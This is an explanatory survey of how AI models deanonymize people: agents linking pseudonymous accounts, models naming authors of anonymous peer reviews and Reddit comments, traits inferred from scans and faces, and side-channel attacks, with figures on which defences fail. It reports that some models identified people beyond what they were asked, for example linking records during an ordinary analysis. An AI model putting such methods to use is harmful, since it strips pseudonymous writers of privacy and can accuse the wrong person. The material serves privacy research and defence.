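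When one person in ten has a match, a proposed match is much more likely to be right. At nine per cent recall, a million searches give 9,000 right matches and at most about 540 wrong ones for people with no match. An attacker willing to find only a minority of the targets can therefore be fairly sure of each one, provided that matches are not extremely rare.

### People whose identity can be checked

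Researchers can score a match only if they know the right answer, and they usually know it because the person didn't hide their identity. On the forum where the team posted its summary, *large scale online deanonymization with llms*, one reader objected that the people in the tests weren't trying to stay anonymous and would have been less careful about what they revealed. Another thought the redacted interviews came closest to a proper test. The agent identified far fewer people from those interviews. Tests that split one account in two don't rely on people who link their accounts, but someone with a secret second account may use it to discuss quite different things.

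The researchers acknowledge that their recall figures may be too high for these reasons. But they argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real users, because a well-calibrated system should not make more of them about an average profile than about a test profile. They therefore focused on results with few wrong guesses.

The reply is reasonable, but even if the rate of wrong guesses stays the same, precision falls when the agent identifies fewer people correctly. The web agent correctly identified 67 of every 100 Hacker News users and named the wrong person for about seven, so 90% of the names it gave were right. If it identified only ten of every 100 more careful users and still named the wrong person for seven, that share would fall to 59%.

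*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), a later test, shows this happening. The researchers had a model write 822 interviews based on real people who had answered Reddit users' questions under their own names. (Li is the researcher who first identified some of Anthropic's scientists.) They then removed direct identifiers and tried to identify the people using 15 combinations of model and settings, most with web search. Professors were the easiest to identify and actors the hardest, because a professor may be the only person working on a topic, while a whole cast shares a film credit. Counting only confident answers, the systems on average identified 51% of the professors and 6% of the actors. When they confidently gave a name, it was right 90% of the time for professors and 48% of the time for actors.

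Those figures work out to about six wrong names per 100 interviews in both groups. The rate of wrong guesses was about the same for easy and hard targets, as Lermen and colleagues argued it would be, but precision still fell by almost half for the hard ones.

The tests remove usernames, but many people use the same nickname or profile picture on several sites. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) points out that an ordinary search can immediately connect accounts that share a distinctive username, while identifying someone with a common name like John Smith takes a lot of work. Somebody who reuses a rare nickname is therefore easier to trace than any of these experiments suggest, even if they never mention their job.

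### Tests since February 2026

Lermen and colleagues kept their code and data private to avoid helping attackers, which also makes their work hard to replicate exactly. The later studies tested the same ability on other data.

The five best systems that Wen and Li tested each named 47% to 48% of the 822 people. The hard part was finding the right web page. When the person's name appeared in a system's search results, the system gave that name 91% of the time. Three of the models could name 15% to 28% of the people without searching. More than half of the sample were journalists, filmmakers, company founders, professors and actors, so these figures apply to people with a public career.

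The same researchers also examined all 1,250 interviews with workers, creative professionals and scientists that Anthropic had published. The first pass produced 124 confident answers, but in 60 of them the model had only found Anthropic's dataset on the web. Over repeated runs, the model consistently identified the same person for each of 43 interviews (3.4%). Consistency is weaker evidence than confirmation, because a model can make the same mistake every time. The model was small, so a stronger one might find more people.

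Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) revisited two old datasets in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. For the Netflix dataset, they gave OpenAI's GPT-5 two of a subscriber's ratings, with the scores and dates slightly altered, and asked it to find that subscriber's record in a pool of 1,000. It found the right record 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the original method and 53% for Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, all of them were nearly always right.

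The other dataset was a collection of search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006. The team picked 40 histories with recurring places, jobs or interests, and excluded people who had searched for their own names. An agent with web access proposed identities, and the researchers found public evidence supporting ten of them. Because the histories were hand-picked, this one-in-four rate does not apply to search histories in general. The searches, some perhaps about illness or debt, were 20 years old when the agent analyzed them.

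In another experiment, Ko and colleagues gave agents pairs of datasets that included the same person, named in one but not in the other. Claude 4.5 linked the two records in 16 of 20 cases, although it had been asked only for an ordinary analysis and not to identify anyone.

The Russian security site SecurityLab reported in October 2026 that Meta's Muse agent connects accounts, old usernames and public data faster than a manual search (Antipov, *Цукерберг собрал идеальный комбайн для деанона, назвав новинку умным помощником*). The article describes what the product can do and does not report harm to a particular person.

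### What gets in the way

Wen and Li tested several defences on 143 interviews in which at least one system had identified the interviewee. Without any defence, the systems identified 75% of the interviewees on average.

| Defence | Average share named |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Masking names, places and organisations | 62.0% |
| Masking them and paraphrasing the rest | 45.9% |
| Replacing identifying facts with false ones | 34.2% |
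| Instructing the system not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

Masking fails because a role, a project and a span of years can point to one person without naming anything. It fails to hide a writer's home town for the same reason. False facts work better but ruin the interview as a source, and some models still named the person after dismissing the contradictions as transcription errors.

The instruction appears to be the most effective protection in the table, but it doesn't protect people from anyone who leaves it out, and it had no effect on some older models. In 37% of the runs where the model withheld a name, it had already retrieved the right one while searching, and in more than half it still described the person's distinguishing details.

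AI companies could try to detect and refuse such requests. Lermen and colleagues doubt this will work, because each stage of their system looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking, and nobody monitors a model that runs on the attacker's own computer. They think websites can do more, by limiting how fast anyone can download users' posts and blocking bulk copying. Lermen suggests in *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* that people who post under a pseudonym ask whether a team of clever investigators could identify them from everything they have written; if so, a model probably can too.

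## Can a model name the author of a single text?

An unsigned letter or the only post from a throwaway account has no history to search. People have long tried to identify who wrote such texts through *stylometry*, the measurement of writing style. This traditionally requires a list of suspects and samples of each suspect's writing. In November 2026, Desai and colleagues showed that the best current models often need neither. Given one review at a time, Claude Fable 5.2 named the writers of more than half of 15,136 confidential peer reviews.

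### Counting small words

The classic case in stylometry is the *Federalist Papers*, 85 essays supporting the US Constitution that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published in 1787 and 1788 under the pseudonym Publius. Hamilton and Madison both later claimed to have written twelve of them. In *Inference and Disputed Authorship* (1964), the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace compared how often the two men used *function words* such as "by", "to" and "upon". Writers use these words on any subject and without much thought, so an essay on taxes can be compared with one on the navy. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, and Madison about once per five thousand.

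Suppose a disputed essay of 2,000 words does not contain "upon". If words occurred at random, the word would be missing from about one in 400 of Hamilton's essays of that length and two in three of Madison's. The likelihood ratio is about 270 to 1 in Madison's favour, or 8 bits of evidence. Writers use words in bursts, which weakens this evidence, but other words add to it. Mosteller and Wallace attributed all twelve disputed essays to Madison, and most historians agree.

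Identifying one person among 100,000 takes nearly 17 bits of information, compared with one bit for choosing between two people. Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues attempted the larger task with blogs in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (2012). People use the nearly interchangeable words "since" and "because" in different proportions, an example Narayanan gives in the post *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012). One such habit is weak evidence of who wrote a text, but a program can combine many of them. According to the same post, earlier methods could distinguish only about 300 authors.

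The team took three posts from one blog and looked for the rest of that blog among 100,000 others. Dark Reading's *How Anonymous Are Your Online Posts?* reported that the program had an average of 20 posts per author for comparison. It chose the right blog about 20% of the time. When it answered only with fairly high confidence, more than 80% of its answers were right, but it found only half as many blogs, about 10% of the total. Accuracy fell gradually as the team added candidates, and much more slowly than in Rocher and colleagues' later forecast for writing style.

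### With and without a list of suspects

All these methods choose from a closed list of candidates. That suits a company looking for the source of a leak among 20 employees whose emails it holds, but nobody has a complete list of suspects, or samples of their writing, for an unsigned text that anyone could have written.

Language models have also made it easier to identify an author from a closed list of candidates. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, studied short scientific texts with candidates who were all experts in closely related fields. Human researchers picked the right author 11% of the time and language models 42%. Double-blind review is meant to hide authors and reviewers from each other, but a reviewer with a chatbot could identify an author in seconds. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted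 LLM Agent*, combined older methods with language models by giving a model measurements of a text's style to reason about. Their agent did best on news articles when it also had a database to draw on.

If someone asks a model "who wrote this?" without listing candidates, the model has to rely on its training both to come up with possible authors and to know how they write. It can therefore name only people it has learned about, and it is very unlikely to be right by chance.

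### How the test avoided memorised answers

Desai and colleagues gave each model a text and asked for the author's name, the supporting evidence and a confidence level. The models had no web access or pool of candidate authors, unlike the matching systems that Lermen and colleagues built. The team removed bylines, bibliographies, acknowledgements and personal links from the texts, but kept in-text citations. It also avoided chat apps, because they can pass details of the user's account to the model. In an early trial, a coding tool quoted its user's email address while attributing a text that the user had written.

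Most of the 18,677 texts were private, to rule out memorised answers. These included 15,136 reviews from the ICML 2020 conference and 398 that six researchers had written for 26 conferences and workshops and volunteered for the test. Nobody had published who wrote these reviews, so the training data could not have contained the answers. Hal Daumé III, a team member who had been a programme co-chair of ICML 2020, ran the tests on the ICML reviews by himself and didn't show the reviews to his co-authors.

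The remaining texts were public but new. The team collected 1,559 signed reviews from 47 journals, 1,258 Reddit comments, 206 stories and 120 papers on language technology, all newer than Opus 5.5. Some of these texts were older than some of the other models. For example, 28% were older than the tested version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, though that model still did very badly.

Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all did better on the private reviews than on the Reddit comments and stories, the opposite of what we would expect if they were repeating memorised answers. Memory may still play a part, since the models mostly name people whose other writing was in their training data.

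### Results by kind of text

The table shows the percentage of texts for which each model named the right author. For papers, naming any co-author counted as correct, and for Reddit comments the model had to give the exact username.

| Texts | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews (15,136) | 55.4 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
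| Volunteers' reviews (398) | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Papers (120) | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Stories (206) | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| Reddit comments (1,258) | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Signed journal reviews (1,559) | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |

Fable 5.2 scored highest on every kind of text. It correctly named the writers of nearly twice as many Reddit comments as Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier. For the ICML reviews, Desai and colleagues counted an answer as correct even if it abbreviated the first name or omitted the middle name. Counting only exact matches lowers Fable 5.2's score from 55% to 50%, which is still far above chance, since a random guess from the full list of 3,342 reviewers would almost never be right.

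The low scores for journal reviews are largely due to AI writing. Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-generated text, labelled 770 of the 1,559 reviews as AI-written, and no model named more than 4% of those reviews' authors. For the rest, Fable 5.2 named 39% of the authors. Prominent authors are also easier to name. For 90 reviews from the *Nature* family of journals, which use many well-known experts, Fable 5.2 was right 78% of the time, Argon 66% and Opus 5.5 57%.

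The Reddit figure overstates how many people are exposed, because the most active users wrote more of the comments and are the easiest to recognise. Fable 5.2 recognised 26% of the 860 users from at least one comment. All the comments were at least 200 words long, and most came from forums on programming, science and other academic subjects. Among these forums, accuracy ranged from 79% in one for the programming language C++ to 13% in one for questions about anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may train more heavily on programming forums to improve their models' coding.

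A model asked an open question about who wrote a text therefore has almost no chance of naming an obscure blogger if it learned nothing about that blogger in training. The 2012 method has a chance of recognising a new post by the same blogger if it has 20 of their other posts.

Fable 5.2's accuracy on the Reddit comments barely changed over five runs, ranging from 29.9% to 31.1%. It was right every time for 25% of the comments and wrong every time for 63%, so asking repeatedly would expose only a few more people.

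### Length, citations and subject

A longer text gives a model more evidence. Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 4 of 29 stories under 500 words (14%) and 13 of 30 over 4,000 words (43%). These rates are rough because there were so few stories, and the longer stories may have come from better-known writers. The volunteers' reviews show a similar gap. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 68% of the ordinary reviews but only 31% of the *meta-reviews*, which sum up other people's reviews and are much shorter. Only two people wrote the meta-reviews, so the gap may be partly due to those two writers rather than to length.

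Reviewers who cite their own papers often reveal who they are. In 2003, a program could identify who wrote a scientific paper 40% to 45% of the time from its citations alone. In the journal reviews, Fable 5.2 named 80% of reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who didn't. But only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained such a citation, so about three-quarters of the model's correct answers came from reviews without one.

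The 17% is also misleadingly low, because Pangram labelled about half of the reviews without self-citations as AI-written. Excluding the AI-labelled reviews raises Argon's score on those without self-citations from 12.5% to 24.6%. The team did not check the ICML reviews for self-citations, because that would have required a new ethics approval, so it is unknown how much of the 55% depends on self-citations.

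A model might also identify a paper's author from its subject alone. To test this, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 partial information about each of the 34 papers that Pangram labelled fully human and asked it to name one senior and one early-career researcher who worked on the problem. They compared these names with those it gave when asked to identify the authors from the full text.

| What Opus 5.5 received | Papers for which it named an author |
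|---|---|
| Five keywords | 12% |
| Title and abstract | 53% |
| Full text | 76% |

Knowing the general subject was rarely enough, but a title and abstract describe the exact problem, and sometimes only a few groups work on it. The rise from 53% to 76% can't all be due to writing style, because the full text also contains citations, methods and datasets, and the model was answering a different question.

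Subject knowledge helps much less with reviews, because many experts could have reviewed the same paper. Opus 5.5 correctly named the reviewer 2% of the time when it saw only the reviewed paper's title and abstract, and 28% of the time when it was given the review.

### When to believe the answer

A model is well *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 30% of the answers it gives with 30% confidence should be correct. The table covers all the recent public texts.

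| Model | Right overall | Average stated confidence | Answers with 25% confidence or more | Share of those that were right | Wrong with 80% confidence or more (share of all answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 27% | 17% | 25% | 87% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 17% | 15% | 18% | 76% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15% | 22% | 27% | 53% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 11% | 14% | 16% | 52% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5% | 43% | 72% | 7% | 5.1% |

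Fable 5.2 is underconfident, and the answers it gives with 25% confidence are usually right. Someone trying to unmask a writer doesn't need accurate percentages, as long as right answers tend to get higher ones than wrong answers. DeepSeek's confidence is useless for this. It gave nearly three-quarters of its answers with at least 25% confidence, and almost all of those were wrong.

As with matching accounts, the 87% would fall if fewer of the targets could be found. Most of the writers here had published research or fiction, or posted long comments in specialist forums. If recognisable writers were a tenth as common and Fable 5.2 still made as many confident mistakes, only about 40% of its confident answers would be right. Someone who used this evidence to name the writer of an ordinary anonymous letter could easily accuse the wrong person.

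### Style and content together

Models' explanations usually cite both style and subject matter. In September 2026 *The New Yorker* published the story "Lost Child", and Fable 5.2 named its author, Joyce Carol Oates, with 93% confidence. Its explanation cited sentence fragments without subjects, sentences beginning with "For", and menacing speech without quotation marks. It gave the deciding factor as "this particular pairing of syntax and subject matter", which is much rarer than either feature alone.

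Fable 5.2 likewise used both argument and spelling to identify the wellbeing researcher. Mosteller and Wallace chose words unrelated to the subject so that it couldn't mislead them. A language model uses any evidence it finds, which makes it more powerful but makes it harder to tell whether it recognised a writer's style or worked out who would hold such an opinion.

A model's explanation can leave out what really led to its answer, but the kind of evidence it cites helps to predict whether the answer is right. Desai and colleagues sorted the explanations for 5,000 ICML reviews by topic. Fable 5.2 was right more often when it cited technical reasoning or references to earlier work, and less often when it commented on the review's layout or on standard phrases from the form. This doesn't show that content matters more than style, because a model may cite layout only when it hasn't recognised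 the author.

The factual claims in the explanations are mostly true. The team had Argon check 5,414 claims by four models against web searches, and it found support for 96% of them. Argon had made some of those claims itself, so it was not an independent judge. The check did not include Fable 5.2.

Knowledge about a writer can also help a model impersonate them. The team gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and the forums they posted in, and had it write two comments in the style of each. The team then showed it the imitations and asked who had written them. For 166 accounts that the model both had knowledge of and had identified from real comments, it named the imitated user in 74 cases (45%). For 149 accounts that it neither had knowledge of nor had identified, it named none of the imitated users. Because the same model wrote and judged the comments, they may reflect its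 idea of the user and might not fool anyone who knows the real one.

### Refusals and rewriting

The models rarely refuse to name an author. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused most often, but for fewer than 2% of the texts. Fable 5.2 gave no name for 6.9% of the texts if replies that the author was "anonymous" are included. When the team reached Fable 5.2 through a different Anthropic product, it gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with 14 in the main test. AI companies could therefore make refusals much more common. The model usually gave the harm of naming the wrong person as its reason for refusing, and seldom mentioned the real author's privacy.

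Writers can also try to disguise their style. Desai and colleagues had Argon rewrite the texts to make the author harder to recognise while keeping the meaning. They made two versions of each text and averaged the results.

| Texts | Opus 5.5, before → after | Argon, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' reviews | 41% → 16% | 41% → 15% |
| Journal reviews (about 700 of them) | 21% → 15% | 24% → 15% |
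| Reddit comments | 17% → 10% | 10% → 7% |
| Papers | 35% → 31% | 32% → 25% |
| Stories | 20% → 16% | 19% → 16% |

Rewriting hid the author best in the volunteers' reviews and least well in papers and stories. A rewritten paper still describes the same research and cites the same work, and a rewritten story keeps its plot. Rewriting did little to hide well-known authors. Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 32 of the 34 stories by the writers it knew best, and an average of 27.5 after they were rewritten. The team did not test Fable 5.2 on the rewritten texts, so rewriting may protect less against the strongest model than the table suggests.

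Zhang and Zhang propose a more targeted defence. Their agent guesses the author, explains the guess, and then uses that explanation to guide the rewriting, much as in the guess-and-edit loop for hiding personal details. They report that this method makes news articles harder to attribute while preserving their meaning.

Judging by the AI-written journal reviews, letting an AI write the whole text hides the author much better than rewriting does. But readers who can tell that an AI wrote it may take it less seriously.

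### Which company's model wrote it?

The same approach can identify AI authors. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, and asked other models who had written them. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Fable 5.2 for 99.8%. These figures measure recall, and precision was much lower. When Fable 5.2 named OpenAI, it was right only 39% of the time, because it also credited OpenAI with many texts from smaller companies. It named the right company for 35% of the texts from the other eight companies, and the exact model for 11% of all texts. Some mistakes may reflect how a model was trained. Fable 5.2 recognised 93% of the texts from Kimi K2.5, by the Chinese company Moonshot, but none from the later Kimi K3, nearly all of which it attributed to Claude. That fits reports that Moonshot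 trained K3 on Claude's output, a practice known as *distillation*. Conventional stylometry supports this explanation. When the team compared the frequencies of 150 common words, along with punctuation and formatting habits, Kimi K3's writing was closer to that of a Claude model than to that of any GPT or Gemini model.

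## What do models read from faces and medical scans that people do not see?

Neural networks can predict facts about people from images in which even specialists see no clue. They can infer a person's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye, and their self-reported race from a chest X-ray. In more disputed studies, models have predicted sexual orientation and political views from faces.

A correct prediction shows that something in the image is correlated with the trait, but not that the trait itself is visible or that the prediction would work on images from elsewhere. That something may be part of the body, but it may also be the make of the scanner or the collar of a shirt.

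### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to tell from a knee X-ray whether a patient avoids beer or refried beans, which should be impossible. According to Medical Economics, the team used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US research project. The networks reached an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, where guessing would score 0.5.

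The networks had picked up other differences between the X-rays that happened to correlate with diet, since eating refried beans leaves no mark on a knee. Medical Independent (2025) gives differences in X-ray equipment as an example, and Hill told Healthcare in Europe that the algorithm could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. In *shortcut learning* like this, a network learns a signal that predicts the answer in its training data but has no real connection to it, so the network may fail when conditions change.

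An invented example shows how clinic, machine and demographics can produce such a score. Two clinics each X-ray 1,000 patients, half of them women.

1. *Clinic*: the clinics serve different towns. At the first, 20% of patients avoid beer, and at the second, 60%.
2. *Machine*: each clinic has its own make of X-ray machine, with slightly different contrast. In training, the network finds that images from the second machine more often carry the label "avoids beer". Ranking patients by machine alone gives an AUC of 0.71.
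3. *Demographics*: women's knees tend to be smaller. If women at each clinic are 20 percentage points more likely than men to avoid beer, a network that can also tell the sexes apart reaches 0.76.
4. *A new clinic*: a third clinic has the second one's machine but serves a town like the first. The machine no longer separates anyone, so only sex helps, and the AUC falls to 0.66. The network also expects 60% of the patients to avoid beer, when only 20% do.

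Testing the network on new patients from the first two clinics would not reveal the problem, because the machines would still correspond to the same towns.

Shortcuts also appear in medical models. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) lists a case where the scanner's identity perfectly predicted hip-fracture labels, and others where networks detected collapsed lungs from the chest drains used to treat them. Such a network would be least useful for patients who have not yet been treated, the group that most needs it.

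### Sex and age from the retina

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks at Google on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The photographs came from 284,335 patients in UK Biobank, a British health study, and EyePACS, a US service that screens diabetics for eye disease. The team tested the networks on 13,025 other patients from the same sources. The table gives the UK Biobank results, except for long-term blood sugar, which only EyePACS had measured.

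| Trait | Score | Network | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | AUC | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Current smoker | AUC | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Age | Average error | 3.3 years | 7.1 years |
| Systolic blood pressure | Average error | 11.4 mmHg | 14.6 mmHg |
| Long-term blood sugar (HbA1c) | Average error | 1.39 points | 1.67 points |
| Body-mass index | Average error | 3.29 | 3.62 |

The sex result is the most surprising, because eye specialists did not know that these photographs revealed a patient's sex. The model is unlikely to have relied on differences between cameras or clinics, since men and women mostly attend the same clinics. Its AUC was also 0.97 in both test groups, although UK Biobank's volunteers were about 90% white and most of the EyePACS patients were Hispanic. But both sources had also supplied training data, so the model was not tested at an unfamiliar clinic.

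To find the cue, the team trained smaller networks that produced heat maps of the areas influencing each prediction. Ophthalmologists examined 100 images and found that the maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The maps for age highlighted blood vessels. *Application of Deep Learning to Retinal-Image-Based Oculomics for Evaluation of Systemic Health* (2022), a review, lists similar areas for two later studies that predicted sex.

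A heat map shows where in an image the useful information is, but not what that information is. *Mask of Truth* (2025) warns that in eye photographs a network may focus on the correct region and still use the wrong feature. So a heat map that highlights the optic disc does not show a doctor how a man's disc differs from a woman's.

A model can also predict one trait by inferring another. Poplin and colleagues used the photographs to predict heart attacks and other major cardiovascular events over five years, with an AUC of 0.70. SCORE, a standard European risk calculator, reached 0.72, though the test group had only 150 such events. Age alone scored 0.66, so a network that can infer age could score close to 0.70 without detecting anything about the heart. *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors* (Gerrits, Elen and colleagues, 2020) reports this effect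 in predictions from retinal images of 3,000 Qataris.

### Race from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks that could tell a patient's race from a scan, which radiologists generally assume nobody can do. They used three collections of chest X-rays, totalling about 680,000 images, and smaller sets of other scans. The labels were the patients' own descriptions of their race, which the team treats as a social rather than a biological category.

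The networks kept nearly all of their accuracy when the team trained them on one collection and tested them on another. To find out what information the networks were using, the team first checked whether other facts about the patients could predict race equally well, then removed information from the images. The first two rows show how well the networks identified Black patients.

| What the model received | AUC |
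|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from the collection used in training | 0.94–0.99 |
| Chest X-rays from a different collection | 0.96–0.98 |
| Body-mass index only | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses only | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build, without the image | 0.64–0.65 |
| X-rays in which doctors had found nothing wrong | 0.94 |
| X-rays with the brightest areas, mainly bone, clipped | 0.94–0.96 |
| X-rays with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
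| Blurred X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |

The signal was hard to remove from the images. Networks still did better than chance with images of only 4 × 4 pixels. When the team divided the X-rays into nine squares, one square was usually almost as informative as the whole picture. The team also filtered out either fine texture or broad shapes. With the broad shapes removed, the networks still performed well even when the team's radiologists could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray.

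These results make it unlikely that the models rely on a single feature. The cue may be spread across the whole image, or there may be several different cues, any of which is enough. The comparison with other patient facts is incomplete, though, because it covers only what hospitals had recorded. Body-mass index, for example, reveals little about how fat and muscle are distributed.

One result does not fit the team's conclusion that disease plays little part. When they trained a network on data in which the racial groups had the same mix of diseases, its AUC was only 0.75. The main article does not explain the drop, which may be partly due to fewer training images. An earlier study of 1,296 patients by another group reached only 0.66.

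Later work on heart ultrasound suggests that some demographic predictions rely on shortcuts. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos, including videos from another hospital. Predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. The researchers concluded that the networks were predicting race from *confounders*, other characteristics that differ between racial groups in the data. In 2026, *SHORTKIT-ML* still listed the recovery of demographic traits from scans as a known example of shortcuts, but this classification does not identify which cue the networks use.

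The X-ray predictions did transfer to other hospitals, so the ultrasound result does not settle the question for X-rays. The transfer rules out a quirk of one hospital as the explanation, but not a confounder common to many hospitals, such as differences in patients' health or living conditions. The scanner is a less likely explanation, because all patients in two of the X-ray collections went through the same locations and procedures.

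Deleting race from a patient's file doesn't stop a network from inferring it from the scan, whatever the cue is. Earlier research found that chest X-ray models wrongly labelled Black and female patients as healthy more often than white and male ones. Gichoya and colleagues do not show that recognising race causes such errors, but they recommend that developers check each model's results by race, sex and age.

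### Sexual orientation from dating photos

In 2018, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University published a study in which they adapted an existing face-recognition network to predict whether someone was gay or straight. They used 35,326 photos from a US dating site, all of white people. *A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019) reports that their model reached an AUC of 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women from one photo. Human judges scored 0.61 and 0.54. Wang and Kosinski thought much of the signal was in face shape, and linked it to hormones before birth.

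Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, argued that the network was more likely picking up grooming, glasses and camera angle. A photo taken from slightly below makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller, and they suspected that straight men take more of their selfies this way. They asked 8,000 Americans about their appearance and habits. In pairs of one lesbian and one straight woman, knowing whether each wore eyeshadow was enough to tell which was which 63% of the time. Seven yes-or-no questions, including ones about make-up, hair length and working outdoors, raised this to 70%, close to the network's 71%.

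The survey shows that style and habits contain enough information to match the network's result for women, but not that the network used them. The essay gives no comparable figure for men, for whom the network did better.

Leuner repeated the experiment with 20,910 dating photos from many countries. His AUC was 0.68 for men and 0.77 for women, so this time the women were easier to classify. He also shrank the photos to 5 × 5 pixels, which leaves 25 coloured squares and no visible jaw or nose. A network trained on these still reached 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women, so the colours and brightness of the face and its immediate background contain much of the signal.

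Leuner's other tests were less favourable to the critics. Head angle correlated only weakly with sexual orientation, and balancing the sample for beards or glasses barely changed the result for men. The three critics had also photographed themselves with different grooming and camera angles, and Leuner's networks gave both pictures of each person the same label. Three people are far too few to settle the matter, and Leuner concluded that he could not separate the effect of face shape from that of presentation.

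In *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang list his thesis and a 2022 article as successful replications. Both did replicate the prediction, but repeating it with more self-chosen photos cannot show what makes it work. Controlled photographs would be a better test. According to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, several studies have found that human judges do no better than chance when pose, lighting, glasses and make-up are the same for everyone.

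Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, also objected that such classifiers are of little use in the general population, where gay people are a minority. Suppose that 5% of men are gay and that the network's scores for gay and straight men follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.81, a cut-off that flags 73% of gay men also flags 27% of straight men, so only about one in eight of the flagged men would be gay.

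### Political views, with and without the beard

In *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, Kosinski (2021) used profile photos of 1,085,795 people in the US, Canada and the UK. Given photos of one liberal and one conservative, his algorithm could tell which was which 72% of the time (equivalent to an AUC of 0.72). When both people had the same age, gender and ethnicity, it was right 69% of the time. For comparison, he cites human accuracy of 55%, from earlier studies that used different photos.

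Kosinski left out the dating-site users who had called themselves something other than liberal or conservative, or had not known what to answer. They made up about half of the users, so the task was easier than judging the politics of a random stranger.

He measured head angle, facial expression, glasses and facial hair, and found that together they predicted politics only 59% of the time. Most of the result remains unexplained, but he did not measure everything in a photo. *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs* (Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen, 2023) found that clothing was also a clue in pictures of Danish local election candidates. The team's network placed 65% of the men on the correct side of politics, but heat maps showed that it relied partly on shirt collars. After the team cropped out everything except the face, accuracy for men fell to 61%, the same as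 for women. The network also tended to classify smiling candidates as right-wing.

In *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation*, Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2023) took the photographs themselves to remove such clues. The 591 participants, mostly young and liberal, wore black T-shirts, removed their make-up and jewellery, shaved off any facial hair and pulled back their hair. They looked straight at the camera with a neutral expression. After adjustment for age, gender and ethnicity, the algorithm's predictions correlated with the participants' politics at 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That corresponds to an AUC of about 0.63, compared with 0.72 for the profile photos. Some of the drop may be due to the much smaller sample.

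Some signal therefore remained after the team removed the most obvious effects of presentation. It may come from face shape, since more liberal participants tended to have slightly smaller lower faces. But the team recorded ethnicity only as white or non-white, so finer differences in ancestry may explain part of the signal.

The paper says that human raters did as well as the algorithm, with a correlation of 0.21, but that figure is the best of 15 results. The team averaged the guesses of one to 15 people per face. One person's guess was no better than chance. The correlation peaked with 11 people, a result based on only 145 faces, and had fallen to 0.02 with 13.

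When Kosinski and colleagues applied a model trained on the laboratory photos to official portraits of 3,401 politicians, the correlation was 0.13 overall and 0.08 in the UK. They accept that even 0.22 is too weak to establish any one person's views. They worry more about the use of such models on large populations, because a campaign sending political messages to millions of people can benefit from guesses only slightly better than chance.

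## What can be recovered from sound, radio emissions and encrypted traffic?

A sound recording can reveal most of what someone types on a laptop, stray radio waves from a monitor cable can reveal much of the text on the screen, and the sizes of encrypted packets can reveal what someone is discussing with a chatbot. Researchers achieved the highest published success rates when they trained their system on the same device or service they then attacked.

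A *side channel* is a physical or timing trace, such as sound or packet size, that a device gives off as a by-product of its work. Researchers usually recover a secret from one in four steps:

1. They record traces while they know the secret, such as the sound of each key along with the key's name.
2. They train a neural network to predict the secret from the trace.
3. They run the network on new traces.
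4. If the secret is text, a language model corrects the network's mistakes by favouring likely words.

In terms of Bayes' rule, the network estimates how well each possible secret fits the trace, and the language model supplies a prior.

### Keystrokes heard by a phone

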